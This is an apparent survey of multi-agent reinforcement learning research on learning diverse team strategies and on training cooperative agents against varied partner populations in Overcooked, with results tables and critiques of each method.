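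This resembles the weighted sum that Zhou and colleagues rejected, except that training adjusts the weights. Each λⱼ rises while the new policy is too close to frozen policy πⱼ, and falls towards zero once the new policy is far enough away. In a football scenario with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, SIPO found an average of 3.0 strategies with adjustable weights and 1.0 with a fixed weight.

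On the two StarCraft maps, Fu and colleagues estimated how widely the states visited by all four policies were spread. On the easier map, the RBF version scored 0.038, the Wasserstein version 0.036 and the best earlier method 0.032. On the harder map, the RBF version scored 0.072, the best earlier method 0.070 and the Wasserstein version 0.056. These scores are weak evidence of different strategies, because in football, four restarted policies that all passed to the same player scored higher on the same measure than four SIPO policies with different passing patterns.

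For football, the researchers therefore counted passing routes, meaning the order in which players had the ball. The table gives the average number of routes among four policies, with the win rate in brackets:

| Method | Three against one and a keeper | Counterattack | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPO, RBF | 3.0 (93%) | 3.3 (70%) | 2.7 (72%) |
| SIPO, Wasserstein | 3.0 (82%) | 3.0 (41%) | 3.0 (56%) |
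| DIPG | 2.7 (93%) | 2.3 (46%) | 1.7 (75%) |
| RSPO | 2.0 (94%) | 2.0 (76%) | 1.6 (23%) |
| Restarts | 2.7 (92%) | 1.7 (50%) | 2.0 (71%) |

SIPO was barely better than restarting in the smallest scenario, but its lead was clearer in the two scenarios with eleven players a side. In those two, the RBF version also won about as often as restarted policies, or more often. When the researchers trained ten policies in the smallest scenario, the Wasserstein version found 5.7 routes, compared with 4.3 for the RBF version and 2.3 for RSPO. But it won fewer games, and its later strategies could be much weaker. In one set of corner policies, the win rate fell from 78% for the first policy to 31% for the fourth.

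The comparison with RSPO is not entirely fair. Fu and colleagues ran RSPO with its settings for the harder StarCraft map, although RSPO's threshold needs adjusting for each task. They also calculated the passing routes from the positions of the players and the ball. SIPO uses these positions in its distance, while RSPO does not.

A better test of the distance measure is to change only that part of SIPO. Replacing the Wasserstein distance with an action-based measure reduced the average number of strategies from 3.0 to 2.7 in the smallest scenario, 2.3 in the counterattack and 1.7 at corners. Adding the players' actions to the states in the RBF version made no difference in the smallest scenario but reduced the number from 2.7 to 1.0 at corners. These results are rough because there were only three runs of each, but they support the argument that comparing strategies by their actions is more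 misleading in larger teams.

### Choosing which teammates must change

One way to keep idle players' actions from counting as a difference between strategies is to compare only selected agents. *Policy Diversity for Cooperative Agents* (Tan, Tian and Denoyer, 2023) lets the designer choose these agents and the known team policies to compare them with. The paper's moment-matching method takes states recorded while a known team was playing and checks what the new policy would do in them. If a selected agent would repeat the known policy's action, the method subtracts a penalty from the reward.

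Tan and colleagues relate this to the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)]

Here x and x′ are samples from the first distribution, y and y′ are samples from the second, and k measures how similar two samples are. The MMD is large when samples from the same distribution resemble each other more than they resemble samples from the other distribution. Tan and colleagues compare the two teams in the same states and code each action as 1 if it matches the known policy's action and 0 otherwise. The MMD is smallest when every action matches and largest when none does.

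The designer could in principle require a minimum discrepancy, but the method uses the penalty because it is simpler. The designer then has to choose the size of the penalty, which also discourages selected agents from repeating an action even where every good strategy needs that action.

The test was a small shooting game in which two learning agents fight a stronger scripted enemy that can turn but not move. Neither agent can win alone. Each can use a gun or a shorter-range bomb that does more damage. Tan and colleagues compared the agents' paths using the Fréchet distance, the length of the shortest leash that could join two walkers as each follows one of the paths from start to finish.

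| Policies compared | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gun only and bomb only | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| Trained to differ from one known policy and from two | 2.80 | 2.40 |
| Trained with one selected agent and with two | 3.20 | 4.40 |

Changing the weapon affected the agents' movements much less than changing the method's settings did. This is useful evidence because the training penalised repeated actions, while the test compared paths. But Tan and colleagues report no win rates, so the agents may have lost more often when they took the new paths. They also did not compare their method with RSPO or any other diversity method.

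### What the designer still decides

All these methods require choosing a distance measure, a threshold and a number of policies, and each choice can change the result. State distance fails if the state includes features unrelated to strategy, because agents can then count as different by changing only those features. In football and StarCraft, Fu and colleagues left out the opponents and measured distance using only the learning team's features.

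The threshold is just as hard to set. Zhou and colleagues varied α for a simulated humanoid and found that, at 0.5, RSPO could accept almost every episode from the start, which made the second policy no more different from the first than a restart would. At 1.5 and 2, RSPO rejected many early episodes and spent much longer exploring. SIPO sets its threshold by training two policies without a constraint and multiplying the distance between them by about 1.2 or 1.4. In the corridor, this threshold would be close to zero if both teams kept left, and higher than any team could reach if they kept to different sides.

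With a sequence, there is at least some warning when the strategies run out. In one 30-round sequence in the hockey game, the first ten policies all scored in at least 10% of attempts, but eleven of the next twenty did not.

Fuchs and colleagues see an advantage in letting the designer define the distance. Game testers can understand and adjust a 2-metre rule, and the rule stays the same while a policy trains. But the rule has a loophole because it records only a policy's average shooting position. One policy learned to shoot from two places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots were more than 2 metres from the average, so later policies could still earn rewards by copying them. RSPO's test would be harder to evade because it measures how likely the frozen policy was to take each action in a given situation.

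Other recent methods try to derive the distance from the agents' behaviour. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) summarises a policy by the states it visits and the actions it takes there. It passes these through a fixed set of random functions and averages the results to give each policy a list of numbers. The distance between two lists approximates the MMD between the policies' behaviour. The method then finds a few directions in which good policies vary most and uses them as the descriptor for an archive. The designer no longer has to name the behaviours but must still choose how many directions to keep and how close two states must be to count as similar. Because the summary includes actions, pushing against a wall would still count as different from standing still.

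Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) improve simultaneous training in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*. They replace the hard threshold with a push between policies that behave alike, which weakens as their behaviour diverges. Strictly following their objective could reward a policy for getting worse at the task, so they keep the weight on the task reward fixed at 1. On simulated robots, 32 policies trained this way had a lower average return than independently trained ones, but the best policies were nearly as good. In the video game Seaquest, the push helped find a better strategy. In four of five runs, the best policy stayed just below the surface and outscored every independently trained policy, all of which stayed near the sea floor.

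A diversity objective cannot help if the agents almost never reach an alternative strategy. In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) found this problem in robot tasks such as pushing a cube, where a different strategy may require touching the object in a different place. They first search for varied sequences of movements, then train policies to reproduce them.

None of these newer tests involved a cooperating team, so they do not replace the StarCraft and football results of 2022 and 2023. Researchers also still have to choose what counts as different. Hedayatian and colleagues applied their method to language models that solve mathematics problems, and described the solutions by features such as the share of Python code and mathematical symbols. Five copies of one model developed clearly different styles and lost only about one percentage point of accuracy, but they differed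 mostly in how they presented their solutions rather than in how they solved the problems.

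## Training a cooperator against a varied population in Overcooked

Research on Overcooked turned Tang and colleagues' idea of training an adaptive agent with a set of different policies into a standard recipe with two stages:

1. Train a population of partners π₁, …, πₙ and freeze them.
2. Train one more agent, the *cooperator*, with a partner drawn from the population in each episode.

If every partner is equally likely to be drawn, the cooperator π_C solves

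maximise (1/n) Σ J(π_C, πᵢ)

The cooperator therefore learns a best response to the mixture of partners rather than to any one of them. Because the partners no longer learn, the cooperator has to do all the adapting.

### Playing safe and adapting

A small game illustrates what a cooperator can learn from training with such a mixture. Two players each choose one of four meeting points and score 1 if they choose the same one. The cooperator also has a safe action that earns 0.6 whatever its partner does.

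If the only training partner always goes to the first point, the best response is to go there too, which earns 1. But a stranger is equally likely to favour any of the four points, so this cooperator averages only 0.25 with strangers. If the population contains two equally common conventions, going to either point earns 0.5 on average, so the cooperator does better by playing safe, which earns 0.6 both in training and with strangers.

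The mixture has to be fairly even for this to work. If seven out of ten partners go to the first point, going there earns 0.7 in training, and the cooperator again learns to copy a single convention.

Now suppose the game lasts ten rounds, the partner keeps its convention, and the cooperator sees where the partner goes. A cooperator that guesses in the first round and then goes wherever its partner went earns 0.25 + 9 = 9.25 on average against the four conventions. Playing safe in the first round instead raises the total to 9.6. Always playing safe earns only 6, and always going to the first point earns 2.5.

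Training with a varied population can help a cooperator in two ways. It can make the cooperator *robust*, so that it plays tolerably well with every partner without knowing which one is present. It can also teach the cooperator to *adapt*, which means working out how the current partner behaves and responding accordingly. Adaptation is worth more in this game, but it takes time and some memory of what the partner has done.

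It also depends more on which partners are in the population. If the training partners use only the first two conventions, the rule "go to the first point if the partner went there, otherwise to the second" earns just as much as "go wherever the partner went". With a stranger who favours the third point, the first rule earns 0.6 over ten rounds and the second earns 9.6. Training favours the second rule only if the population includes more conventions.

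### Fictitious Co-Play

The simplest way to build a population is to repeat self-play from different random starts. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, did this for Overcooked and called the method Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). They trained 32 partners separately and saved a version of each before training, when it had reached about half its final reward, and at the end. The separate runs can settle on different conventions, and the saved versions, or *checkpoints*, provide partners with different levels of skill without extra training. The cooperator had a network with memory and trained with all 96 checkpoints.

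Training the 32 agents with one another would not produce a varied population, because each agent would gain by adopting the others' convention. But separate runs can still miss a convention that training rarely reaches, just as restarts can miss the better solution in the stag hunt.

Strouse and colleagues tested cooperators with three kinds of unfamiliar partner: a network trained to imitate recorded human play, self-play agents of varying design and skill, and completely untrained agents. The table gives the average number of soups per episode across five kitchens:

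| Cooperator's training | Human model | Varied self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| FCP without past checkpoints | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| FCP with varied network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Varied network designs, no past checkpoints | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Including past checkpoints among the training partners more than doubled the score with the human model. Varying the partners' network designs helped only when there were no past checkpoints. The number of training runs mattered less. Paired with the human model, FCP delivered 8.4 soups with four runs, 9.1 with eight, 10.2 with 16 and 10.6 with 32, and the score hardly changed after that.

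Four runs with past checkpoints therefore did much better than 32 runs without them, which suggests that variety in skill mattered more than variety in conventions. The result also fits Gessler and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar situations cause much of the failure in Overcooked. An untrained partner creates many of these by wandering or standing in the way, and in most kitchens the cooperator can still cook alone. Learning to do so is a form of robustness that doesn't require recognising any convention.

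In the 2021 study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with partners trained in different ways. They delivered more soups with FCP agents than with agents trained by self-play, together in a population, or with a model of human play. They also preferred FCP agents to all three, though their preference over the agents trained with a human model was slight.

The recordings offer some clues about why. In kitchens with two pots, the human players used both fairly evenly, at about 57% to 43%. The FCP agents' split was similar, but the other agents strongly favoured one pot. The FCP agents also spent more time moving than the other agents in all but one kitchen, which suggests they got stuck behind people less often.

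### Trajectory diversity

FCP leaves it to chance whether the partners' conventions differ. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reward the difference directly. Their method, TrajeDi, departs from the two-stage recipe because it trains the partners and the cooperator at the same time. It maximises

Σ [ J(π_C, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ, πᵢ) ] + J(π_C, π_C) + α JSD(π₁, …, πₙ)

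The cooperator has to play well with itself and with every partner, and each partner also has to play well with itself. The last term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the partners differ:

JSD = (1/n) Σ E[ log( πᵢ(τ) / π̄(τ) ) ]

Here τ is an episode played by partner i, πᵢ(τ) is the product of the probabilities that partner i assigns to the actions in τ, and π̄(τ) is the average of that product over all partners. The divergence is 0 if the partners behave identically and log n if the partner can be identified from every episode. It equals the mutual information between the episode and the partner's identity, so it resembles DIAYN's objective but uses whole episodes instead of single states.

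Whole episodes are easy to tell apart for trivial reasons. Two partners that differ in one irrelevant action out of 100 already reach the maximum of log 2. TrajeDi therefore evaluates the difference around each step t and gives less weight to actions further away. It replaces πᵢ(τ) with

δᵢ,ₜ(τ) = Π πᵢ(aₖ | sₖ)^w, where w = γ^|t − k|

The product runs over all steps k. The method replaces π̄(τ) with the average of δᵢ,ₜ(τ) over the partners and then averages the logarithms over t. With γ = 1, this is the ordinary divergence. With γ = 0, it compares the partners one step at a time, and a single different action in 100 steps contributes about 0.007. This γ is not the discount factor for rewards.

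Lupu and colleagues tested the idea in a game where one player picks one of ten rows and the other picks one of ten columns. Column 1 scores 1 point with either row 1 or row 2. Each of rows 3 to 10 scores 1 point only with the column of the same number, and a near miss among these scores 0.02. Ordinary self-play can settle on any of the ten best pairs.

With two partners and the best available cooperator, the terms of the objective are:

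| The two partners' choices | Sum of returns | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Both use row 5 with column 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Row 5 with column 5, and row 7 with column 7 | 4 | log 2 |
| Row 1 with column 1, and row 2 with column 1 | 5 | log 2 |

Only the last arrangement lets the partners differ while the cooperator succeeds with both. The diversity term therefore breaks the tie in favour of column 1 in every run.

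The researchers trained 50 populations of two partners. With the diversity term, cooperators from different populations played perfectly together. Without it, they did only slightly better than chance and no better than agents trained alone, so training a common best response does not by itself prevent collapse.

The method relies on a feature of Overcooked that the corridor lacks. In the corridor, no single step suits both a partner who keeps left and one who keeps right. Having two such partners adds log 2 to the diversity term but lowers return by one point, so it raises the objective only if α is above about 1.44. Even then, the cooperator can work with only one of them unless it has time to observe its partner.

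In a longer paper with the same title, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) applied TrajeDi to Hanabi. They started from Hu and colleagues' method, which already avoids some arbitrary conventions. Agents trained with that method without a population averaged 23.65 in cross-play, and cooperators trained with a pool of such agents averaged 23.66. Adding TrajeDi raised the average to 24.09, while self-play scores stayed close to 24.2 in all three cases. As in the matrix game, training with a population helped only when the objective rewarded its members for differing.

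Two partners may be too few in a larger game. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested methods on a matrix game with 50 actions per player. With a population of two, TrajeDi kept its high self-play return, but its cross-play return dropped sharply. Their method gives all partners a shared network with a small separate part for each, which reduces the computation needed for large populations. It also performed poorly with two partners, though less so than the other methods, and improved markedly with more.

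### Maximum entropy populations

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, compare partners' actions in single states, which avoids calculating the probabilities of whole episodes. Their method, MEP, trains each partner in self-play with the reward

r − α log π̄(a | s)

where π̄ is the average of all the partners' policies. The bonus has the same form as in Sheng and Paleja's method. Its average is the entropy of π̄, which has two parts:

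H(π̄) = (1/n) Σ H(πᵢ) + JSD

The first part is the average randomness of the individual partners, and the second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them in a single state. Zhao and colleagues want both kinds of variety, but the bonus does not distinguish between them. In the corridor, the average policy of a left-keeping team and a right-keeping team has an entropy of log 2, and so does the average policy of two teams that choose sides by coin toss, so only the task reward favours two clear conventions over random play.

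The weight α therefore has to be small. Overcooked has six actions, so the highest possible entropy is log 6, or about 1.79. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, the population's entropy was 0.99 without the bonus and reached 1.79 at a weight of 0.04. Five deterministic partners could reach at most log 5, or about 1.61, so at least part of the increase came from partners acting randomly. An average policy so close to uniform suggests that the partners had learned little about cooking.

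Zhao and colleagues gave the bonus a weight of 0.01 in four of the five kitchens. At that weight, entropy rose only to 1.15 in Counter Circuit and fell slightly in Coordination Ring, from 0.88 to 0.84. The bonus evidently did not always make the population more varied, as measured by entropy, but removing it made the final cooperators worse.

The second stage of MEP also differs from FCP. Instead of drawing partners evenly, it ranks them by how badly the cooperator currently does with them and draws partner i with probability

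pᵢ = rankᵢ^β / Σ rankⱼ^β

The hardest partner has the highest rank. The final population had 15 members, three checkpoints for each of five partners. With β = 3, the hardest partner appeared in 23% of episodes, and the hardest three together in 58%.

This shifts training from maximising the average return towards maximising the worst one. In the game with four meeting points, if seven out of ten partners favour the first point, going there is best on average but earns nothing with the other three. Playing safe earns 0.6 with every partner. Drawing those three partners more often in training makes the safe action the better choice.

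Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the cooperator's return with a human partner. Suppose that in every situation, a person's probability for each action is within a fraction ε of some training partner's probability. The cooperator's return with that person is then more than (1 − ε)^T times its worst return with the population, where T is the number of steps. This bound is very weak for a full game of Overcooked, because over 400 steps even a 1% difference reduces the guaranteed return to about 2% of the worst training return.

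In the experiments, MEP scored higher than FCP and TrajeDi in all five kitchens when paired with a model of human play. MEP used five training runs and FCP used ten, but Strouse and colleagues had used 32 for FCP, and their results suggest that ten is too few for it to do its best. When paired with real people, MEP also had the highest average score and did about as well as pairs of humans.

Some of the behaviour in those games looked like adaptation. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents had learned to deliver soup in only one direction around the kitchen. The MEP agent went clockwise or anticlockwise depending on where the person stood. The person's position was enough to choose a direction, so the agent did not have to remember earlier moves.

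This flexibility can be limited. *PopGen* (2026) paired cooperators with partners that either only filled pots or only plated and served soup. The FCP and MEP cooperators kept to plating with both partners, and did little when the partner was already plating.

Even so, the basic method is still in use. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) uses 16 self-play partners, with a Jensen–Shannon term to vary their style and past checkpoints to vary their skill.

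### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

All of these cooperators train and play in the same kitchen. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, vary the kitchen instead. In their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), an agent plays only with itself but gets a new layout m in each episode:

maximise E[ J(π, π; m) ]

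The first test used a grid game called Dual Destination, in which two agents start on opposite sides and have to reach different green squares. On a fixed grid, one agent can always go up and the other down, or the reverse, so agents from separate self-play runs often clash. When the squares and starting positions move, a rule such as "go up" no longer works. The agents need a rule based on the layout, perhaps taking the nearer square, and separate runs are more likely to find the same one.

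On the original grid, which the CEC agents had never seen in training, their cross-play score was 0.93, close to the 0.955 that an ideal partner responding perfectly to both conventions would have scored. FCP agents scored lower, even though they had trained on that grid. When Jha and colleagues added a second pair of squares that the agents could use instead, giving four solutions, the CEC score fell to 0.40. This was still better than FCP's 0.25, but it shows that training on varied layouts does not remove every arbitrary choice.

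For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that places ingredients, pots, plates and serving points in different positions. It can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. They excluded the five standard kitchens from the CEC agents' training and used them as a test. The CEC agents still had a higher average cross-play return there than FCP agents trained in those kitchens. In 100 new kitchens, the FCP agents scored zero.

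CEC agents without memory could not reach a positive score even in Dual Destination. Memory lets an agent learn during an episode how the layout works and what its partner is doing.

Jha and colleagues then had 80 people play in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, the two standard kitchens they considered hardest. People scored higher with CEC agents than with FCP agents, but lower than with E3T agents. E3T is a form of self-play in which the training partner acts partly at random and a network learns to predict the partner's actions. Unlike the CEC agents, the E3T agents had trained in the test kitchens.

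The participants nevertheless rated the CEC agents as more adaptable and less frustrating than the E3T agents, and collided with the CEC agents less often. The ratings and the scores measure different things, since an agent that gets out of someone's way can be pleasant to work with without helping the pair make more soup.

The first attempt to combine varied kitchens with varied partners failed. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's random partner behaviour to CEC, the average cross-play return in the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They suspected that the harder training problem needed a larger network and more training time.

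### Changing both

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, made the combination work with a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They first train partners separately in self-play across many kitchens and save early, middle and late checkpoints, as in FCP. They then freeze the partners and train a cooperator with a new combination of partner and kitchen in each episode:

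maximise E[ J(π_C, πᵢ; m) ] − λL

L is the error on an additional task, in which the cooperator predicts the next state of the game from its memory of the episode and its own next action. That state depends partly on what its partner is about to do, so the task encourages the network to keep track of the partner. The cooperator's cross-play return was clearly lower without this task.

The researchers first tested the method in a foraging game in which two agents must reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Self-play and FCP agents failed when the goals moved to new positions. CEC agents coped with new positions but did worse with new partners, because separate runs had formed different conventions about which goal to choose. When both the partner and the positions were new, CEC agents earned about half as much as CECP agents. Varied environments alone did not stop conventions from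 forming, but a population of CEC agents gave the cooperator several conventions to learn from.

The same thing happened in Overcooked. In one Coordination Ring situation, some members of the partner population preferred to start moving clockwise and others anticlockwise, even though they had all trained on varied kitchens.

Zhang and colleagues then ran a trial with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Each person was assigned to one kitchen and played a short game with an agent from each of six methods: CECP, FCP, MEP, CEC, CoMeDi and PACE. CoMeDi chooses partners that cooperate badly with one another, and PACE rewards the cooperator for identifying its partner. People scored significantly more with CECP than with any of the other five. They also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. This result is strong because CECP, unlike FCP,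 MEP, CoMeDi and PACE, had not trained in the test kitchens.

However, the trial did not include E3T, which had outscored CEC in the same two kitchens in the earlier trial. It also had no CECP agent without the prediction task, so it does not show how much of the improvement with people came from the varied partners.

There is more direct evidence that the cooperator responds to its partner. A simple classifier could identify from the cooperator's network activity whether the partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and its accuracy improved as the episode went on. The cooperator's actions also varied with the partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it was carrying an onion while the nearer pot held one onion and the other held two. With a skilled partner, it usually used the nearer pot and left the partner to supply the last onion. With an unskilled partner,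 it more often went to the other pot and completed the soup itself.

Most of this evidence concerns the partner's general skill. Zhang and colleagues note that the network captures general skill better than an individual partner's specific intentions. Recognising a beginner is useful in Overcooked, but it would not reveal which of four meeting points that person prefers.

CECP also succeeded without an unusually diverse population. Zhang and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between partners' actions, averaged over the five standard kitchens. CECP's partners scored 0.30, compared with 0.31 for FCP, 0.34 for MEP and 0.43 for CoMeDi. These averages can obscure near-duplicates, since two of the MEP partners in Forced Coordination had a divergence of only 0.005. The figures don't show that less diversity is better, because the methods differ in too many other ways. However, in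 *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that cooperators trained with their most behaviourally diverse Overcooked population did worse with new partners.

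## A more diverse population that trained a worse cooperator

In the study by Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues, the most varied population trained the worst of five cooperators. We would expect the opposite if varied partners prepare a cooperator for strangers. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) included the study in *ToM4AI 2026*, a volume of workshop papers on *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others want, believe or intend.

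### How the search built and measured its partners

The researchers used a quality-diversity archive, which keeps the best team it finds for each kind of behaviour. They described a team by three counts per episode: onions taken from the dispenser, dishes taken from the dispenser, and ingredients put in a pot. They divided each count into ten ranges, which gave the archive 1,000 cells.

Their search algorithm, CMA-MAE, draws network weights from a bell-shaped distribution, tests the resulting teams, and shifts the distribution towards weights that improved the archive. The researchers also made new teams by swapping members between two archived teams. To keep the search manageable, they started every agent as a copy of an agent already trained with PPO and changed only the last layer of its network. The search ended after 25,000 candidate teams.

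Hedayatian and colleagues compared this population with existing ones from FCP, MEP, TrajeDi and Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), each with 36 agents. HSP gives its partners random extra rewards or penalties for events such as picking up a plate, so they come to prefer different subtasks. For each population, they trained a cooperator with memory three times and tested it with unfamiliar partners in six kitchens.

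They measured the populations' variety in three ways. *Skill variance* is the variance of the teams' average returns. *Event dispersion* starts from a list of how often each team did each subtask, finds the five directions in which these lists vary most, and adds up the logarithms of the variances:

event dispersion = log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λ₅

*Joint dispersion* is the same, but with the team's return added to its list.

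A fourth measure tests what the cooperator has inferred about its partner. The researchers paired the cooperator with one training partner for the first half of an episode and another for the second half. A cooperator that has learned to expect certain behaviour from the first partner should lose points after the swap, so the measure is the average return without a swap minus the average return with one.

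| Population | Score with new partners | Loss from swap | Event dispersion | Joint dispersion | Skill variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 0.51 | 32.81 | 8.61 | 9.22 | 14.32 |
| MEP | 0.47 | 9.82 | 6.65 | 7.50 | 16.97 |
| TrajeDi | 0.46 | 6.59 | 7.24 | 7.99 | 16.24 |
| FCP | 0.38 | 11.84 | 7.46 | 8.20 | 16.36 |
| Quality-diversity search | 0.24 | −8.55 | 10.34 | 10.72 | 4.77 |

The quality-diversity population had the highest event dispersion. Its lead over HSP is equivalent to about 40% more variance in each of the five directions. It had an advantage on this measure because it was produced by searching for variety in three of the counted events. But the cooperator trained with this population scored 37% below FCP's and less than half as much as HSP's.

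### What the partner swap reveals

Across the five populations, the rank correlation with the cooperator's score (from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones) was −0.4 for event dispersion, 0.3 for skill variance and 0.7 for the loss from swapping partners. Hedayatian and colleagues conclude that a population that teaches the cooperator to model its partners helps more than one that is merely varied.

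The evidence for this is thin. With only five populations, a random ranking would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Without the quality-diversity population, the correlation for the swap measure falls to 0.4, and the one for event dispersion changes from −0.4 to 0.2. The study shows that a much more varied population can still train a worse cooperator, but it doesn't establish that more variety generally makes cooperators worse.

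The swap measure is also hard to interpret. A cooperator that treats all partners alike should score about zero, because every partner appears equally often in the first and second halves, but the quality-diversity cooperator gained 8.55 points from swaps. Hedayatian and colleagues suggest that it follows the same policy with everyone, but this alone would not explain the gain. Perhaps some partners complemented each other, with one filling the pots before the swap and the next serving the soup. The measure is also in points, so a cooperator with a low score can lose only a few points from a swap.

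### Weak partners

The cooperator may have been worse because many of the varied partners were incompetent. A partner that does nothing useful teaches the cooperator to cook alone, and adding more such partners teaches it little else. The archive could include teams with such partners because the minimum return for entering an empty cell was just below zero. Hedayatian and colleagues report how much the teams' returns varied but not how high they were, so weak partners remain a plausible cause.

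Too little variety in skill could also have contributed to the poor result. The population's skill variance was at most a third of any other's, and Strouse and colleagues had found that partners from different stages of training were very valuable. But low skill variance is not enough to explain a bad result, because HSP had the lowest variance of the other four populations and trained the best cooperator.

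### Four behaviours and two responses

Partners can also be competent and visibly different without requiring the cooperator to do anything differently. Suppose a cooperator and its partner earn 1 point in each round that they end at the same landmark, A or B. They play several rounds, and the cooperator sees where its partner went only after each round. There are four possible partners, each of which behaves the same way in every round:

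| Partner's behaviour | Cooperator goes to A | Cooperator goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to A | 1 | 0 |
| Takes a detour to A | 1 | 0 |
| Walks straight to B | 0 | 1 |
| Takes a detour to B | 0 | 1 |

The four partners follow four different paths, but there are only two best responses, "always A" and "always B". A population with both A-walkers has as much trajectory diversity as one with an A-walker and a B-walker, but only the second gives the cooperator a reason to learn from where its partner went. Two of the four partners picked at random will need the same response one time in three.

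*Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example and calls differences between partners *superficial* if they leave the best response unchanged. It measures diversity by pairing each partner with the best responses to the others. If the best response to one partner works just as well with another, the second partner adds little. The paper also excludes partners with whom no policy can reach a minimum return.

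*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) formally defined the target. A *coverage set* contains a best response to every possible partner, and it is *minimum* if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. For the four partners above, "always A" and "always B" form a minimum coverage set.

In most tasks, nobody can list every partner, so their algorithm looks for a fixed number of partners πᵢ and responses ρᵢ that earn high returns together and satisfy two conditions for every other pair j:

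J(ρᵢ, πᵢ) ≥ J(ρⱼ, πᵢ) + τ

J(ρᵢ, πᵢ) ≥ J(ρᵢ, πⱼ) + τ

Here τ is a small positive margin. Each partner must do better with its own response than with any other response in the set, and each response must do better with its own partner than with any other partner. The two A-walkers cannot both qualify, because going to A earns the same with either. In experiments on two-player games, this method trained more robust cooperators than earlier methods across a wider range of problems. The researchers credit this to the method finding new responses instead of repeating old ones. The designer still has to guess how many partners to look for.

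A small difference in a partner's behaviour can also require a different response. In *PopGen*'s tests, a self-play agent served 5.6 soups per episode with a partner that filled the pots and started them cooking. With a partner that filled the pots but did not start them, the agent fetched 22.5 dishes and served no soup, because it never started a pot itself. Even PopGen's cooperator, which served 8.1 soups with the first partner, served only 0.7 with the second.

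Superficial differences between agents could easily explain the quality-diversity result. The three counts do not record which way a team moves around the kitchen or which pot it uses, and every agent started as a copy of the same trained agent. So the population could vary widely in how many onions its teams moved while keeping the original agent's conventions. But Hedayatian and colleagues did not measure how many different responses the partners required, so this explanation is untested.

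### Specialists and overfit partners

A cooperator can learn to recognise its partners only if each one behaves consistently. In *Diversity Is Not All You Need* (2024), Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul separate this property from diversity. They used a version of Overcooked with several recipes and recorded the recipe X that each team completed. For a partner Z drawn from the population,

diversity = H(X)

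specialisation = −H(X | Z)

where H is entropy. The sum of the two is the mutual information between the partner and the recipe. If four partners each cook their own recipe, diversity is log 4 and specialisation is 0, its maximum. If all four choose among the recipes at random, diversity is still log 4, but specialisation falls to −log 4 and the recipe reveals nothing about the partner.

Partners can also be *overfit*, meaning they succeed with their training teammate but fail even with an ideal cooperator. Charakorn and colleagues found that populations of unspecialised or overfit partners trained less robust cooperators. To fix this, they trained new agents to earn reward with the overfit partners, then used the new agents as training partners instead. The new agents kept the overfit partners' specialities but were much easier to work with.

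These results fit HSP's success in the Hedayatian study. HSP's varied rewards encourage partners to specialise in different subtasks, and its cooperator lost by far the most from a swap.

### A mixture that is hard to learn

One cooperator may be unable to learn all the different responses its partners need, even when each partner behaves consistently. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob then guesses the number, earning 1 point if correct and losing 1 if wrong. Either player can opt out of a round for 0 points. Bob learns the true number after each round.

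There are 24 ways to match the four numbers to the four signals. If all are equally likely, a Bob that sticks to one code loses 8 points on average, while a Bob that always opts out earns 0. A Bob that opts out until it has learned what a signal means averages about 13 points, but it has to remember earlier rounds and use them correctly, which is much harder to learn than always opting out. When Ni and colleagues trained a single Bob with a growing pool of Alices, Bob coped with small pools but settled on a fixed strategy as the pool grew.

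Their alternative divides the pool into groups and trains a specialist for each. They measure the similarity of two teams A and B by how well they work together compared with how well each works alone:

s(A, B) = [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ] / [ J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂) ]

A clustering algorithm uses these similarities to choose the number of groups. In one kitchen, it sorted ten teams into three groups. The method then trains a best response for each group and a network that predicts what a partner from that group intends to do next, such as picking up an onion. A general network learns to predict the intentions of partners from all groups. During a game, the cooperator chooses the group whose network's predictions have been closest to those of the general network, and it can switch groups at every step.

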